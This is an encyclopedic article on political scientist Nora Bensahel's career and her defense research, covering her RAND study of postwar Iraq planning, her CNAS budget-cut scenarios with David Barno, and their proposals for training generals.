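# Nora Bensahel: Career and Work as a Defense Analyst

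## From Stanford to Johns Hopkins: the career in order

Nora Bensahel is an American political scientist who studies U.S. defense policy, coalition warfare, and how armed forces change during wars. She teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington, D.C. She and David Barno, a retired Army lieutenant general, write Strategic Outpost, a column on military affairs for the online publication War on the Rocks. Before working at universities, she spent more than a decade at think tanks.

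A defense analyst at a think tank studies questions of government policy, such as how large an army should be or what went wrong in an occupation. Most of the job is interviewing officials and officers, reading budgets and military documents, comparing cases, and writing up the findings with recommendations. Analysts have no command authority, so any influence they have comes through reports, briefings, the press and testimony to Congress. According to the Reserve Forces Policy Board's *Dr. Nora J. Bensahel*, a Pentagon biography of July 2018 and the fullest account of her career, Bensahel has testified to Congress, comments often in the media, and has published in scholarly journals such as *Survival* and the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Many American defense analysts alternate between think tanks and government jobs, but Bensahel's biography lists advisory roles and no full-time government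 post.

### Cornell, Stanford and Harvard

Bensahel earned a BA, magna cum laude, from Cornell University, then an MA and a PhD in political science from Stanford, according to *Nora Bensahel*, her American University staff profile. At Stanford she was a research assistant for William J. Perry, who was President Clinton's secretary of defense from 1994 to 1997. She also held fellowships at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, where political scientists work alongside physicists and engineers on subjects such as nuclear weapons, and at Harvard's John M. Olin Institute for Strategic Studies, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington founded. Such fellowships usually fund a young scholar for a year or so to finish a dissertation or turn one into a book.

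Bensahel's dissertation was almost certainly "The Coalition Paradox: The Politics of Military Cooperation". *Understanding Contemporary Military Coalitions and Coalition Defection*, a book chapter on why states join and leave coalitions, cites that title in a footnote with Bensahel's name, Stanford University and the year 1999. The footnote does not call the work a dissertation, but scholars normally cite dissertations with a university in place of a publisher, and the year fits the rest of Bensahel's career. The chapter also cites work from 2019, so the thesis was still being cited at least twenty years after Bensahel wrote it.

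Coalition operations were a timely subject in 1999, the year of NATO's air war over Kosovo. A coalition operation is a military operation that several countries carry out together, whereas an alliance is a standing commitment that may never lead to a fight. Some coalitions work through an alliance such as NATO, while others form for a single task and then dissolve. Bensahel continued to work on the topic in her first job.

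### RAND

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit corporation two years later. Most of its income comes from research contracts, mainly with the U.S. government, and it runs separate research centers for the Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A RAND defense study therefore usually starts from a question that a Pentagon office is paying RAND to answer. That office reads the report first, and the public gets it later if the material is unclassified.

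Bensahel stayed at RAND for more than eleven years and rose to senior political scientist. The Reserve Forces Policy Board biography doesn't say when those years began or ended, but two publications help date them. The Women's Media Center's directory of women experts for journalists lists, under Bensahel's name, a 2011 RAND report on building up Afghan security forces and an October 2011 report from the next employer, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The RAND report is weak evidence about timing, since a report can come out after its author has left. The CNAS report is better evidence, and Bensahel was very probably at CNAS by that October. If the RAND years ran unbroken up to the move, they began in 2000 at the latest. That leaves hardly any gap after a doctorate in 1999, so the Stanford and Harvard fellowships probably fell mostly before the degree.

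By this timeline, Bensahel was at RAND during the attacks of September 11, 2001, the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and the long campaigns that followed. The reports closely follow those events and include a study of how the United States planned for the occupation of Iraq and a chapter on how foreign militaries had handled the service of gay troops.

### CNAS and American University

CNAS is smaller and much younger than RAND. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, both former Pentagon officials, founded it in Washington in 2007, and Flournoy left two years later to become the Pentagon's head of policy. It relies mainly on grants and donations from foundations, companies and governments. It can choose more of its own subjects than RAND, and it aims its work at Congress, officials and journalists, often in short reports timed to current political debates.

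Funding could bias research at both RAND and CNAS. A RAND analyst may frame a study too narrowly because the client framed the question narrowly. CNAS's donors include weapons makers, which have money at stake in the defense budgets its analysts write about. This doesn't mean that any given report is wrong, but it is a reason to keep the funder in mind when reading Bensahel's work from either place.

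Bensahel served first as deputy director of studies and then as senior fellow and co-director of the Responsible Defense Program, according to CNAS's *Women in National Security* (2017). The second job mattered more for her later work, because in it she and Barno wrote reports on defense spending and the education of generals. She also began writing for a different audience. The Women's Media Center list, which is only a selection, includes a piece for *Foreign Policy* magazine's website from October 2011, the month of the first CNAS report, and another from July 2012 on the lessons of a Syria wargame. Think tanks like CNAS want their staff to write such articles.

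By October 2017, the date of the CNAS profile, Bensahel had become a Distinguished Scholar in Residence at American University's School of International Service, also in Washington. While there, she was also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs, according to a biography from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia. A nonresident fellow normally has a main job elsewhere and no desk at the think tank, but can write and speak under its name.

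University researchers have no client waiting for the answer to a particular question, and they write first for students and other scholars. Many people who move to a university begin to write for academic journals and little else, but Bensahel's column with Barno, which was coming out monthly in 2018, addressed officers and officials much more than professors. Barno had a parallel appointment at American University as Distinguished Practitioner in Residence.

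### Johns Hopkins

Bensahel moved to SAIS in the summer of 2018. The author note under Barno and Bensahel's *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), a column published on June 19, still lists both writers at American University, while the Reserve Forces Policy Board biography lists her at SAIS "as of July 2018". The author note may have been out of date, so the appointment may have been settled a little before the column appeared.

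Bensahel's first title at SAIS was visiting professor of strategic studies. Later biographies list her as professor of practice. A visiting professorship is, at least on paper, temporary. Universities give the title professor of practice to people whose standing rests largely on professional work, in this case policy research, and the post usually comes with a renewable contract but no tenure. The new title therefore suggests a more settled place on the faculty.

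Bensahel's title seems to have changed around the end of 2020 or not long after. Bookswagon's *Nora Bensahel*, a bookseller's author note, still has visiting professor. It appears beside *Adaptation Under Fire*, the book on wartime change that Bensahel wrote with Barno, which came out in October 2020. The biographies with the newer title describe the same book as "recently-published". The bookseller's note may predate the book's release, though, because booksellers tend to copy their notes from publishers, who write them months ahead. War on the Rocks' *Nora Bensahel*, the author page for the column, also has visiting professor above a list of articles that runs to March 2025, most likely because nobody updated the description.

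In 2026 the Australian Army Research Centre's *Nora Bensahel* gave her post as professor of practice and senior fellow at the Philip Merrill Center for Strategic Studies. Biographies from the Women's Media Center and the Leadership Council for Women in National Security (*Nora Bensahel*) give the same post. The three share whole sentences and evidently come from a single text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. Still, the Australian page is recent enough to list a 2026 appointment.

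Bensahel's SAIS biographies, from the first onward, list her as a senior fellow at the Merrill Center, the part of the school that deals with strategy and war. The center has close ties to the Pentagon. Mara Karlin, whom Pulitzer Center's *Mara Karlin* describes as its executive director, had worked for five secretaries of defense. Such a center suits an analyst who wants to keep writing for practitioners while working at a university.

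### Teaching, boards and advisory work

Bensahel began teaching long before her first full-time university post. For more than ten years she was an adjunct professor (a part-time teacher hired by the course) in the Security Studies Program at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. She taught master's-level classes and received the school's Alumni Leadership Council Teaching Award. Her Reserve Forces Policy Board biography lists the Georgetown job as already finished in 2018, so those years of teaching after her doctorate must have overlapped with one or more of her full-time jobs.

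The Reserve Forces Policy Board advises the secretary of defense on the National Guard and the reserves, the part-time forces that the United States calls up in a war or a domestic emergency. Bensahel was a member in July 2018 and had left by the time her later biographies were written. Of all her roles, this one was the closest to the inside of the Pentagon, though it was only advisory.

Bensahel was also an adjunct member of the research staff at the Institute for Defense Analyses in 2018. The institute is a nonprofit that operates federally funded research centers and works almost entirely for government clients. An LCWINS biography from after the book's publication lists the position as current. The Australian Army Research Centre's biography omits it, possibly because the appointment has ended or because someone shortened the text.

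Bensahel is also a former board member of LCWINS, which promotes women for senior national security posts, and of the President's Council on Cornell Women, an alumnae group at the university where she earned her first degree.

### The 2026 Keogh Chair

Bensahel's most recent appointment comes from Australia. Her page on the website of the Australian Army Research Centre, the Australian Army's in-house research body, lists an item titled "2026 Keogh Chair - Dr Nora Bensahel".

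The chair is a short visit with no teaching post. Each year the Army selects an academic in strategic or war studies to tour Australia and speak at public events to raise the profile of debate on land warfare, as the Australian Army Research Centre's *E.G. Keogh Visiting Chair* explains. The chair is named after Colonel Eustace Keogh, who enlisted underage in the First World War, served again in the Second, and became the first editor of the *Australian Army Journal* in 1948. Keogh wanted officers to write short pieces of 1,000 to 1,500 words for the journal. Bensahel, who has written columns for a military readership for years, fits that tradition rather well.

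Earlier holders of the Keogh Chair include Audrey Kurth Cronin, an expert on terrorism and technology, whose topic in 2015 was "Seeking Victories against Hybrid Adversaries", according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *2015 Keogh Chair*. Risa Brooks, a political scientist at Marquette University who studies relations between soldiers and civilians, held the chair in 2025. She spent two weeks on tour with the Army and gave the keynote address at that year's Chief of Army Symposium, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported.

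The evidence shows that Bensahel was selected, but not that she made the visit. The research centre's 2026 entry gives no date and describes no tour or lecture, although its heading, "Outcome", might suggest a completed visit. The obvious occasion would have been the 2026 symposium, which the Australian Army (2026) scheduled for October 7 and 8 in Perth under the theme "Hardwired for Adaptation". One session was to deal with the character of contemporary war, and another with how an army can make constant adaptation part of how it works, which is very close to the subject of *Adaptation Under Fire*. However, the Army's announcement names no keynote speakers, and the similarity in subject does not prove that Bensahel was in Perth.

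## Studies at RAND: coalitions, Iraq and military personnel

Early work at RAND built on Bensahel's doctoral thesis on coalitions. RAND's list of Bensahel's publications begins in 2001 with two studies of the Kosovo air war. After September 11, American officials needed help from European police forces and finance ministries at least as much as from European air forces, because al-Qaeda had members, bank accounts and safe houses in Europe.

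### Coalitions against terrorism

*The Counterterror Coalitions* (2003), which Bensahel wrote alone for the U.S. Air Force, examined whether the United States should work with Europe through NATO, through the European Union, or with one government at a time. A journal article, "A Coalition of Coalitions" (2006), extended the question beyond Europe. In it, Bensahel argued that there were several coalitions against terrorism, with different members doing military, financial, police and intelligence work, although politicians usually spoke of them as a single body.

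The work divides this way because each task needs different partners. An intelligence service that shares a secret risks losing the source, so it shares with a few partners it trusts. Freezing an account in one country achieves little if the owner can move the funds to another, so financial rules need as many members as possible. Police need warrants and extradition treaties, and in Europe the EU was taking over part of that law. Troops and aircraft belong to national governments, whatever NATO decides. A country with a large banking sector and hardly any army can therefore be important to the financial work but contribute very little to military operations.

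Bensahel concluded that the United States should handle military and intelligence cooperation mostly with individual states, and should take more of its financial and police cooperation to multilateral bodies such as the EU. Recent events partly supported her military advice. NATO invoked its mutual-defense clause for the first time on September 12, 2001, yet Washington ran the Afghan campaign itself and chose among the forces that individual allies offered. NATO did take on a large military task in August 2003, when it assumed command of the international security force in Kabul, though member governments still decided what their own troops could do there. Her broader claim about separate coalitions held up better, since France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq but kept working with the United States against terrorist networks.

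### After Saddam: the planning

In Iraq, the failures of cooperation were mostly among offices of the U.S. government. *After Saddam* (2008), published by RAND, is Bensahel's fullest study of those failures. It is the volume on the occupation from a wider project that the Army commissioned soon after the invasion began in March 2003. Two Army staff offices, one for operations and one for resources, paid for the project. Bensahel wrote the volume with Olga Oliker, Keith Crane, Richard Brennan, Heather Gregg, Thomas Sullivan and Andrew Rathmell. They set out to explain why the United States was so unprepared for what followed Saddam Hussein's fall.

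The analysts used military units' after-action reports, official databases, press coverage and many interviews. Most interviewees chose to stay anonymous, though the acknowledgments thank more than forty by name, including David Petraeus, then a lieutenant general. The analysts relied heavily on the memoir of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, for their account of his thinking. This is a weakness because Franks published the memoir in 2004, when it was widely known how badly the occupation was going.

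Bensahel's name comes first, which usually marks the lead author, but she shared the work with others. Crane, Oliker and Rathmell had all worked for the occupation authority in Baghdad and wrote the chapter on it partly from experience. They knew details that an outsider would have missed, but they were also judging a former employer.

On November 27, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered a plan for removing Saddam. General Franks's plan had four phases. The first two were preparation, Phase III was the main fighting, and Phase IV was everything afterward. Phase IV would consist largely of stability operations, meaning military work to restore order and basic services during or after a war. By his own account, Franks told President Bush that December that this phase would take years, and later spoke of as many as 250,000 troops. So there was planning for the aftermath, and RAND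 rejects outright the view that there was none.

At the headquarters for ground forces, Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson ran a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's plan to find the flaws. By mid-February 2003 some of the planners had concluded that the campaign would destroy every means the regime had of controlling the country, and that the greatest danger would come just after the collapse. They warned of terrorists crossing the borders, rising crime and unprotected key sites. Their commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, heard the briefing but kept the combat plan, and nobody on the staff raised the matter again. McKiernan saw the Iraqi army as the more immediate threat, and there weren't enough troops to fight it and guard the country at the same time.

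McKiernan did approve a follow-on plan, called ECLIPSE II, in case the fighting did not end as hoped. The final draft is dated April 12, 2003, three days after Baghdad fell. The planners still counted on Iraqi officials to keep local services running, and their estimate of the troops needed for security assumed a working police force. They started from the units they already had and never worked out how many the job required. As U.S. troops entered Baghdad, Franks and Rumsfeld stopped the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements without consulting the planning staffs, who had assumed that troops would keep arriving.

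RAND compared the resulting force with earlier interventions. Kosovo had 20 peacekeepers for every 1,000 inhabitants, while Iraq had 6.6 troops and Baghdad only 2.4. At Kosovo's ratio, Iraq would have needed 526,000 troops, more than the roughly half a million soldiers in the whole active U.S. Army. The 526,000 figure is only a rough guide, since RAND cautions that terrain, violence and the mission all change the requirement. But the comparison does show how thinly the force was spread, especially in Baghdad.

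Many offices in Washington had ideas about postwar Iraq, but nobody chose among them. The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, oversaw interagency committees from the summer of 2002. CIA representatives missed many of the meetings, and Rumsfeld's office kept sending different people, often too junior to decide anything. Military planners repeatedly asked for policy guidance. They did not know, for instance, whether a general or a civilian would govern Iraq. Guidance arrived in late March 2003, after the war had begun.

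RAND's analysts did not consider the State Department's Future of Iraq project a plan, although it has a reputation as a good one that the Pentagon discarded. In a passage reproduced in Talking Points Memo's *RAND Report Comes Down Hard on Franks, DOD, State Dept*, they wrote that the project set no priorities and could not have been carried out as it stood. They still faulted the Defense Department for ignoring the questions the project raised and for keeping its leader, Tom Warrick, out of the new office for postwar Iraq.

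That office, the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance, had about eight weeks to prepare. A presidential directive of January 20, 2003 gave the Defense Department charge of postwar Iraq, and the retired general Jay Garner took over the office. Garner's staff did not see the war plans until shortly before the invasion. They had meant to start work in Basra, in the south, once troops had secured it, but in the second week of March Garner learned that most of the troops would drive straight for Baghdad. The staff waited out the fighting at the Kuwait Hilton, about 45 minutes from the military headquarters. Garner reached Baghdad on April 21, and three days later Rumsfeld told him that Bush intended to send L. Paul Bremer as permanent envoy.

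Senior officials throughout the government shared a set of expectations, and RAND traced much of the trouble to these:

| What senior officials expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The fighting would end cleanly and leave a stable country | An insurgency began almost at once |
| Iraqis would welcome U.S. troops as liberators | Initial goodwill faded as disorder continued |
| Ministries would keep working under new leaders | Ministries proved hollow, and looters gutted most of their buildings |
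| War would bring hunger and mass flight | Supply networks survived, and few people needed emergency aid |
| Infrastructure would need little repair | The military campaign spared most of it, but looting and years of sanctions had left it in poor shape |

The agencies had drawn up detailed joint plans only for humanitarian relief. RAND did not consider the other expectations foolish when officials formed them, but officials were wrong to leave them unchallenged and to prepare for nothing else.

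### The occupation and the lessons for the Army

Bremer's Coalition Provisional Authority governed Iraq from May 2003 until June 28, 2004. It had to run the country while building Iraqi institutions that could take over, and the two jobs interfered with each other. It was always badly understaffed. RAND put its staffing at half the authorized level, and many of those who came had no government experience and soon left. Hardly any of them worked outside Baghdad, so soldiers and marines did most of the rebuilding elsewhere. The military command did not answer to Bremer, and it and the Authority had to work out their relationship as they went along.

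At the Ministry of Electricity, the number of director general posts, roughly the level of an American assistant secretary, rose from 12 to 80 between August 2003 and February 2004. Many went to people with ties to ministers or to members of the Iraqi Governing Council, the advisory body that the occupation authority had appointed. Bremer's advisers could see the patronage but had too few people to stop it. Police advisers had a worse problem because they needed officers on the street immediately but also needed time to train a competent force.

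The record was mixed. The authority revived the central bank and introduced a new currency. At the handover, water supply had improved and electricity output was near its prewar level, but oil production was still below its earlier peak. RAND acknowledges in the preface that the analysis can seem "overly focused on the negative", because its purpose was to find problems. This makes it more useful for understanding what went wrong than for judging the occupation as a whole.

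RAND judged that the worst failure was probably that nobody was clearly assigned responsibility for security right after the main fighting, with enough troops to provide it. Its main recommendation was therefore that planners start with the political situation they want at the end of a war and work backward to the battles. They should drop the numbered phases, which encourage everyone to leave the aftermath to others, and prepare for several outcomes. The Army should also expect its soldiers to do civilian work, since civilian agencies can't arrive quickly where there is no security.

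RAND admits that nobody can prove this would have prevented the insurgency, but it strongly infers that early order would have left insurgents less room to organize. The case is convincing for the looting, which more troops with clear orders could have limited. It is weaker for the insurgency, which was also fueled by political decisions such as Bremer's order of May 23, 2003 dissolving the Iraqi army. McKiernan's choice suggests another limit. The planners under him had foreseen much of the danger, but they got no extra soldiers as a result. Planning backward from the peace helps only if civilian leaders will fund the larger force that such a plan may require.

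Bensahel (2006) made the argument briefly in *Mission Not Accomplished*, a journal article she wrote alone. She blamed a dysfunctional interagency process, overly optimistic assumptions and a lack of planning for other outcomes. The shortage of civilians during the occupation then made matters worse, because it pushed the military into leading much of the reconstruction. Her point about other outcomes applies more to Washington than to the ground headquarters, which at least attempted a second plan, ECLIPSE II.

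### Why the study took until 2008 to appear

*Mission Not Accomplished* came out in June 2006, two years before the longer study became public. According to RAND's preface, the team submitted its final draft in October 2004, but the text cites interviews from as late as May 2005, so the analysts evidently kept revising. Press accounts date the submission to 2005. Either way, the Army had the study for about three years before it was published.

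The delay became public in February 2008, when the *New York Times* reported that the Army had buried the study, then titled "Rebuilding Iraq". On March 4, Representative Waxman of California, who chaired the House oversight committee, asked the secretary of the Army for both the classified and unclassified versions (Waxman 2008). RAND released the public volume on June 30.

The officials who spoke to the *Times* disagreed about the reason. A civilian Army official said that timing had nothing to do with it and that RAND had taken "a broader perspective" than the Army had wanted or commissioned, according to the Las Vegas Sun editorial *reconstruction disaster* (2008). The editorial also reported that another Pentagon official said the reason was a wish to avoid friction with Rumsfeld.

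The Army's explanation has some merit. The study was meant to help the Army with its own plans and doctrine (the official principles a military teaches about how to fight), but it also covered the White House, the State Department and Iraqi fuel prices. Still, that breadth would justify asking for a shorter report, and the version published in 2008 kept all of those chapters. The Las Vegas Sun also noted that Army rules forbid officials to withhold analysis because it is critical. The Rumsfeld explanation is plausible for 2005 but much less so for 2007, since Rumsfeld left office at the end of 2006. RAND's preface gives the date of the draft but no reason for the delay.

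The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, credits press reports and pressure from Congress with getting the study published. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The Army was becoming more open about Iraq by then anyway. *Two Iraq Reports Now Available* (2008), a blog post on government documents, records the release of the Army's own history of the occupation's first phase at about the same time. This volume was also not the only one to be published slowly, as RAND's public overview of the whole project is dated 2015.

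The delay weakened the study's impact, because advice that would have been pointed in 2004 was close to official policy by 2008. In November 2005 the Pentagon had told the services to give stability operations a priority comparable to combat, and in December 2006 the Army and Marine Corps had issued a new counterinsurgency manual. Bensahel's article had also already presented the main argument to scholars, so the Army had held back the detailed evidence much more than the conclusions.

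The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, later cited the study when discussing Washington's switch in May 2003 from a short occupation to a long one. According to the Inquiry, RAND's analysts believed that this change left Bremer's authority without usable plans and made Iraqis suspect that the United States had broken a promise to hand over power quickly. *After Saddam* supports the first point in its summary, where RAND says the authority was weak because nobody had planned for an occupation government.

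### Gay troops and the experience of other armed forces

Since 1993, American law had barred openly gay people from military service under the policy known as "don't ask, don't tell". In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered a review of the effects of repeal, and RAND updated a study it had done for the Pentagon in 1993. Bensahel worked on the updated study's chapter about foreign militaries.

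Opponents of repeal feared that openly gay troops would damage trust within units. Several allies had already lifted their bans, including Canada in 1992 and Britain in 2000, after Britain lost in the European Court of Human Rights. Neither country saw the mass resignations or collapse in discipline that some officers had predicted. RAND's study as a whole concluded that gay Americans could serve openly without serious harm to the force if commanders managed the change well.

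Few soldiers in Britain and Canada came out at first, so things may have stayed calm partly because daily life in most units hardly changed. The American forces were also far larger and recruited from a more religious population. Gates could not predict from foreign experience how many Americans would refuse to reenlist. But that experience was directly relevant to the claim that openness in itself ruins a fighting unit, because British and Canadian troops were then fighting alongside Americans in Afghanistan. Congress voted for repeal in December 2010, and the ban ended the following September.

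## Writing with David Barno on budgets, officers and the military profession

In October 2011, CNAS published *Hard Choices*, a report on how to cut the defense budget. Bensahel wrote it with David Barno, a retired lieutenant general, and Travis Sharp, a CNAS fellow. It is probably the first thing Bensahel and Barno wrote together, since he had come to CNAS in May 2010 and she in 2011. She has written most of her major work since then with Barno.

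### A general and a political scientist

Barno graduated from West Point in 1976 and spent much of his career in the Rangers, the Army's elite light infantry. He led a Ranger company in the invasion of Grenada in 1983 and parachuted into Panama in 1989. In October 2003 he went to Afghanistan to set up a new headquarters in Kabul, and for 19 months he commanded more than 20,000 U.S. and coalition troops in the country. The U.S. military had issued no official counterinsurgency doctrine since Vietnam, so Barno based his plan partly on his old West Point class notes and the writings of T. E. Lawrence. He put his headquarters in the U.S. embassy compound and ran a joint civilian and military campaign with Ambassador Zalmay Khalilzad. This was a closer arrangement than the one Bensahel's team at RAND found in Baghdad.

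After Afghanistan, Barno briefly managed the Army's bases. He retired in 2006 and ran a center for Middle Eastern and South Asian studies at the National Defense University until he moved to CNAS.

The joint reports don't show who wrote which parts. Barno evidently supplied inside knowledge of how the Army works, and he often used his own career as evidence. Bensahel was trained as a researcher and had worked on RAND studies for more than a decade. In June 2013, according to the trade news site Breaking Defense, she said she wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, to speak up for budget reform because people in uniform have a credibility that civilians can't match. A retired three-star general brings some of that credibility to a think tank report, which helps explain the partnership's appeal. The risk is that readers will accept a general's anecdotes without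 asking for the data they would expect from a political scientist.

Barno left CNAS for American University in January 2015, and Bensahel moved there the same year. Both became fellows at the Atlantic Council and later moved to SAIS, where they have taught four graduate courses together, including one on the human side of battle and one on wartime adaptation.

### Four ways to cut the defense budget

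Congress passed the Budget Control Act in August 2011, during a fight over the national debt. The law capped spending for ten years and told a special committee of Congress to find at least $1.5 trillion more in savings. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings by mid-January 2012, automatic cuts would follow, half of them from defense. The Pentagon's base budget, which leaves out the cost of wars, was then about $530 billion a year.

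In *Hard Choices*, Barno, Bensahel and Sharp (2011) worked out what the armed forces would look like after budget cuts of four different sizes. At the time, the Pentagon planned to keep 520,000 soldiers, 187,000 marines and 11 aircraft carriers.

| Savings over ten years | Soldiers | Marines | Carriers | Risk, in the authors' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $350–400 billion | 482,000 | 175,000 | 11 | Modest and acceptable |
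| $500–550 billion | 482,000 | 175,000 | 10 | Significant but acceptable |
| $650–700 billion | 460,000 | 162,500 | 10 | High |
| $800–850 billion | 430,000 | 150,000 | 10 | Very high |

In all four scenarios, the authors left plans for special operations forces unchanged and put $15 billion into long-range combat drones. They cut planned purchases of F-35 fighters and small coastal warships, and canceled or delayed new Army vehicles and radios. They expected naval and air forces to matter most in the coming years, especially in the western Pacific. They also reasoned that a mistaken cut to the Army would be easier to reverse, because the country can raise new ground troops faster than it can reopen a closed production line for ships or aircraft.

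The authors judged that cuts beyond $500 billion to $550 billion would put the United States at high risk of failing at its existing strategy, unless leaders scaled back their aims or reformed military pay and benefits. Personnel costs took about a third of the base budget, but the scenarios left pay and benefits alone because changing benefits also affects who joins the military and who stays.

Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Hard Choices report is a good start* (2011) praised *Hard Choices* for pricing individual programs when most of the debate was vague. But the reviewer considered the report only a summary, and thought later studies should name the missions the services would have to drop and show how each smaller force would handle a crisis.

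The criticism is fair, and the report's tables strengthen it. Six broad items, including intelligence, civilian staff and research, account for more than half of the savings in every scenario. The savings from each of the six grow in the ratio 3:4:5:6 from the mildest scenario to the harshest, which suggests that the authors took a flat percentage off each item and then raised it in steps. Research and development is the largest cut in all four scenarios, from $56 billion to $112 billion, even though the authors wanted more money for breakthrough technology. They may have meant to drop weaker projects and keep the promising ones, but the tables give only a total for research.

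Barno submitted the report to the Senate Budget Committee in 2012 with his testimony, *Perspectives on the President's Fiscal Year 2013 Budget Request*. By then the special committee had failed, and the automatic cuts began in 2013. Congress later eased the caps several times, so the deepest cuts never came and nobody can check the report's warning about them.

### The "seven deadly sins"

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Defense Spending* (2013), Barno and Bensahel turned to the Pentagon's internal costs, this time including pay and benefits. Their co-authors were Jacob Stokes, Joel Smith and Katherine Kidder. They argued that if these costs kept growing, the Pentagon would have to pay for them by cutting troops, training and new weapons. CNAS's *The 7 Deadly Sins of Defense Spending* (2013), the authors' own summary, gives a remedy and an estimate for each fault:

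| Fault | Main remedy | Savings over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Too many headquarters and staff | Cut overhead by 5 to 10 percent | $100–200 billion |
| Poor business practices | Combine orders, use online auctions, pass an audit | $46 billion |
| Late and overpriced weapons | Make trade-offs early, train buyers better | $50–100 billion |
| Surplus bases | Close domestic bases | Up to $17 billion |
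| Pay rising faster than in private firms | Slow the raises | $25 billion |
| A pension that only 17 percent of troops receive | Give recruits retirement accounts that they keep after four years | $38 billion |
| Rising health costs | Raise fees and co-payments, mostly for retirees | $64 billion |

The estimated savings add up to between $340 billion and $490 billion. The $150 billion difference comes entirely from two items, overhead and weapons buying, and the authors conceded that savings on weapons would be hard to measure. The lower total is therefore safer to quote, though it still includes $150 billion from these two items.

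Breaking Defense noted that none of the seven faults was new and described much of the talk at the launch as glum, because few people there expected anyone to lead the reform. Barno called Congress the "primary sinner" on base closures, pay and health care. The paper put those three at no more than $106 billion, though, and the Pentagon already had the legal power to deal with overhead, business practices and weapons buying, which together were worth at least $196 billion. Barno admitted that the department was doing very little about the faults it could fix itself.

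At the end of July 2013, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the results of a review of the Pentagon's budget choices. In *Decisions Deferred*, Barno and Bensahel (2013) complained that the review listed options but settled almost nothing. Bensahel also criticized a national defense panel in her own Defense One article, "Why 'More' Is Not a Better Plan for US Defense", saying the panel had missed a chance to help the Pentagon find new solutions.

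The pension proposal was the most successful. Since 2018, new recruits have had retirement accounts with government contributions, alongside a smaller version of the old pension. Barno and Bensahel don't deserve much of the credit, because a Pentagon advisory board had recommended such accounts before they did, and a congressional commission recommended them afterward.

### How the services choose and train generals

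Kidder also worked on the next report, *Building Better Generals*, with Barno, Bensahel and Kelley Sayler, another CNAS researcher. In the report, published on October 28, 2013, the four wrote that twelve years in Iraq and Afghanistan had "distorted the skills of the officer corps" and left less time for education. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the passage in *Think Tank Calls for Building Better Generals*.

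The authors saw a mismatch between how officers earn promotion and the work they do afterward. Most officers who receive a first star have excelled at tactics and fighting, according to a news story that CNAS reposted. But most jobs above that level consist of managing supply, personnel, technology or budgets. Breaking Defense's *How To Get Best Military Leaders* (2013) cites the authors' figures from an Army study, which show that 65 percent of one-star posts, 80 percent of two-star posts and about 92 percent of four-star posts are not operational.

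The services also moved generals to new jobs every year or two, often into fields they didn't know. Barno told Breaking Defense that he had gone from commanding in Afghanistan to running Army bases around the world "literally overnight", as "a complete neophyte". Courses for generals lasted days or weeks at most, too short to teach them a new field, and in the authors' view served mainly for networking.

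As a remedy, they proposed splitting generals and admirals into two tracks from the two-star rank upward. Officers on the operational track would command forces, and those on the enterprise track would manage the institution. Of the roughly 60 officers who reach two stars each year, 20 to 30 would attend an American version of Britain's Higher Command and Staff Course, which lasts three months and grades its students strictly. Officers on both tracks would stay longer in each job. Three- and four-star officers would also face clear accountability, including performance reviews.

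If only a fifth of two-star posts are operational, a course for a third to a half of new two-star officers would produce more trained commanders than there are commands. Bensahel and Barno may have wanted a surplus to choose from. Barno argued that civilians shouldn't take the management jobs because someone who buys weapons or runs supply lines for an army should know from experience what happens when these fail.

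A notice in *Foreign Policy*, *How we can make better generals* (2013), called the report "a terrific study". Two replies on The Bridge, a military blog, were more critical. In *On 'Building Better Generals'*, Rich Ganske (2013) liked the ideas on education but thought the report focused too much on people who were already generals and too little on developing future leaders. Donald Vandergriff, a military historian, went further in *Addendum to "On 'Building Better Generals'"* and blamed the "up or out" system, under which officers must win promotion on schedule or leave. He argued that longer careers would only keep the officers produced by that system in office longer, and he wanted to replace it with "up or stay" and a much smaller officer corps.

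Vandergriff also suggested, without offering evidence, that the authors had held back to protect future funding. His main point is stronger, and Barno came close to conceding it. In the same Breaking Defense interview, Barno said the system was tilted against innovators and mavericks, and repeated a retired four-star officer's remark that "we drive out the best generals at lieutenant colonel". If that is right, many of the people who should take a better course for two-star generals will have left the military before they reach that rank.

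### An Army for three periods

In February 2014 Bensahel and Barno represented CNAS in a budget exercise with other think tanks. *Strategic Choices Exercise* (Bensahel and Barno 2014) assumed that U.S. strategy would continue much as before, with no major stability operations soon and a smaller military role in Europe. Weeks later Russia annexed Crimea, and by the summer the Islamic State had seized much of northern Iraq.

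Barno and Bensahel (2016) set out their response in *The Future of the Army*, a report for the Atlantic Council. The report divides their advice into three periods, which its subtitle lists as "Today, Tomorrow, and the Day After Tomorrow."

Barno and Bensahel used "Today" to mean the years from 2016 to 2020. They argued that in this period the Army should get more fighting power from the force it already planned to have, with more armored brigades on active duty, new heavy cavalry units for reconnaissance, and better defenses against aircraft and chemical weapons. They also proposed hybrid brigades that would mix full-time soldiers with members of the National Guard and Army Reserve under one commander. The part-time soldiers would have to volunteer for more than the usual 39 training days a year, and Congress would have to change some laws on command. An earlier scheme, which attached Guard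 units to active divisions without fully integrating them, had worked badly in the 1991 Gulf War.

In the "tomorrow" period, 2020 to 2025, the Army would sort its units by how soon they could deploy: within about four months of the start of a war, within ten, or later. It would store more equipment overseas, train some units specially for fighting in cities, and plan to replace whole units lost in a large war. It would also press Congress again to close bases, because the Pentagon estimated that a third of the Army's base infrastructure was unnecessary.

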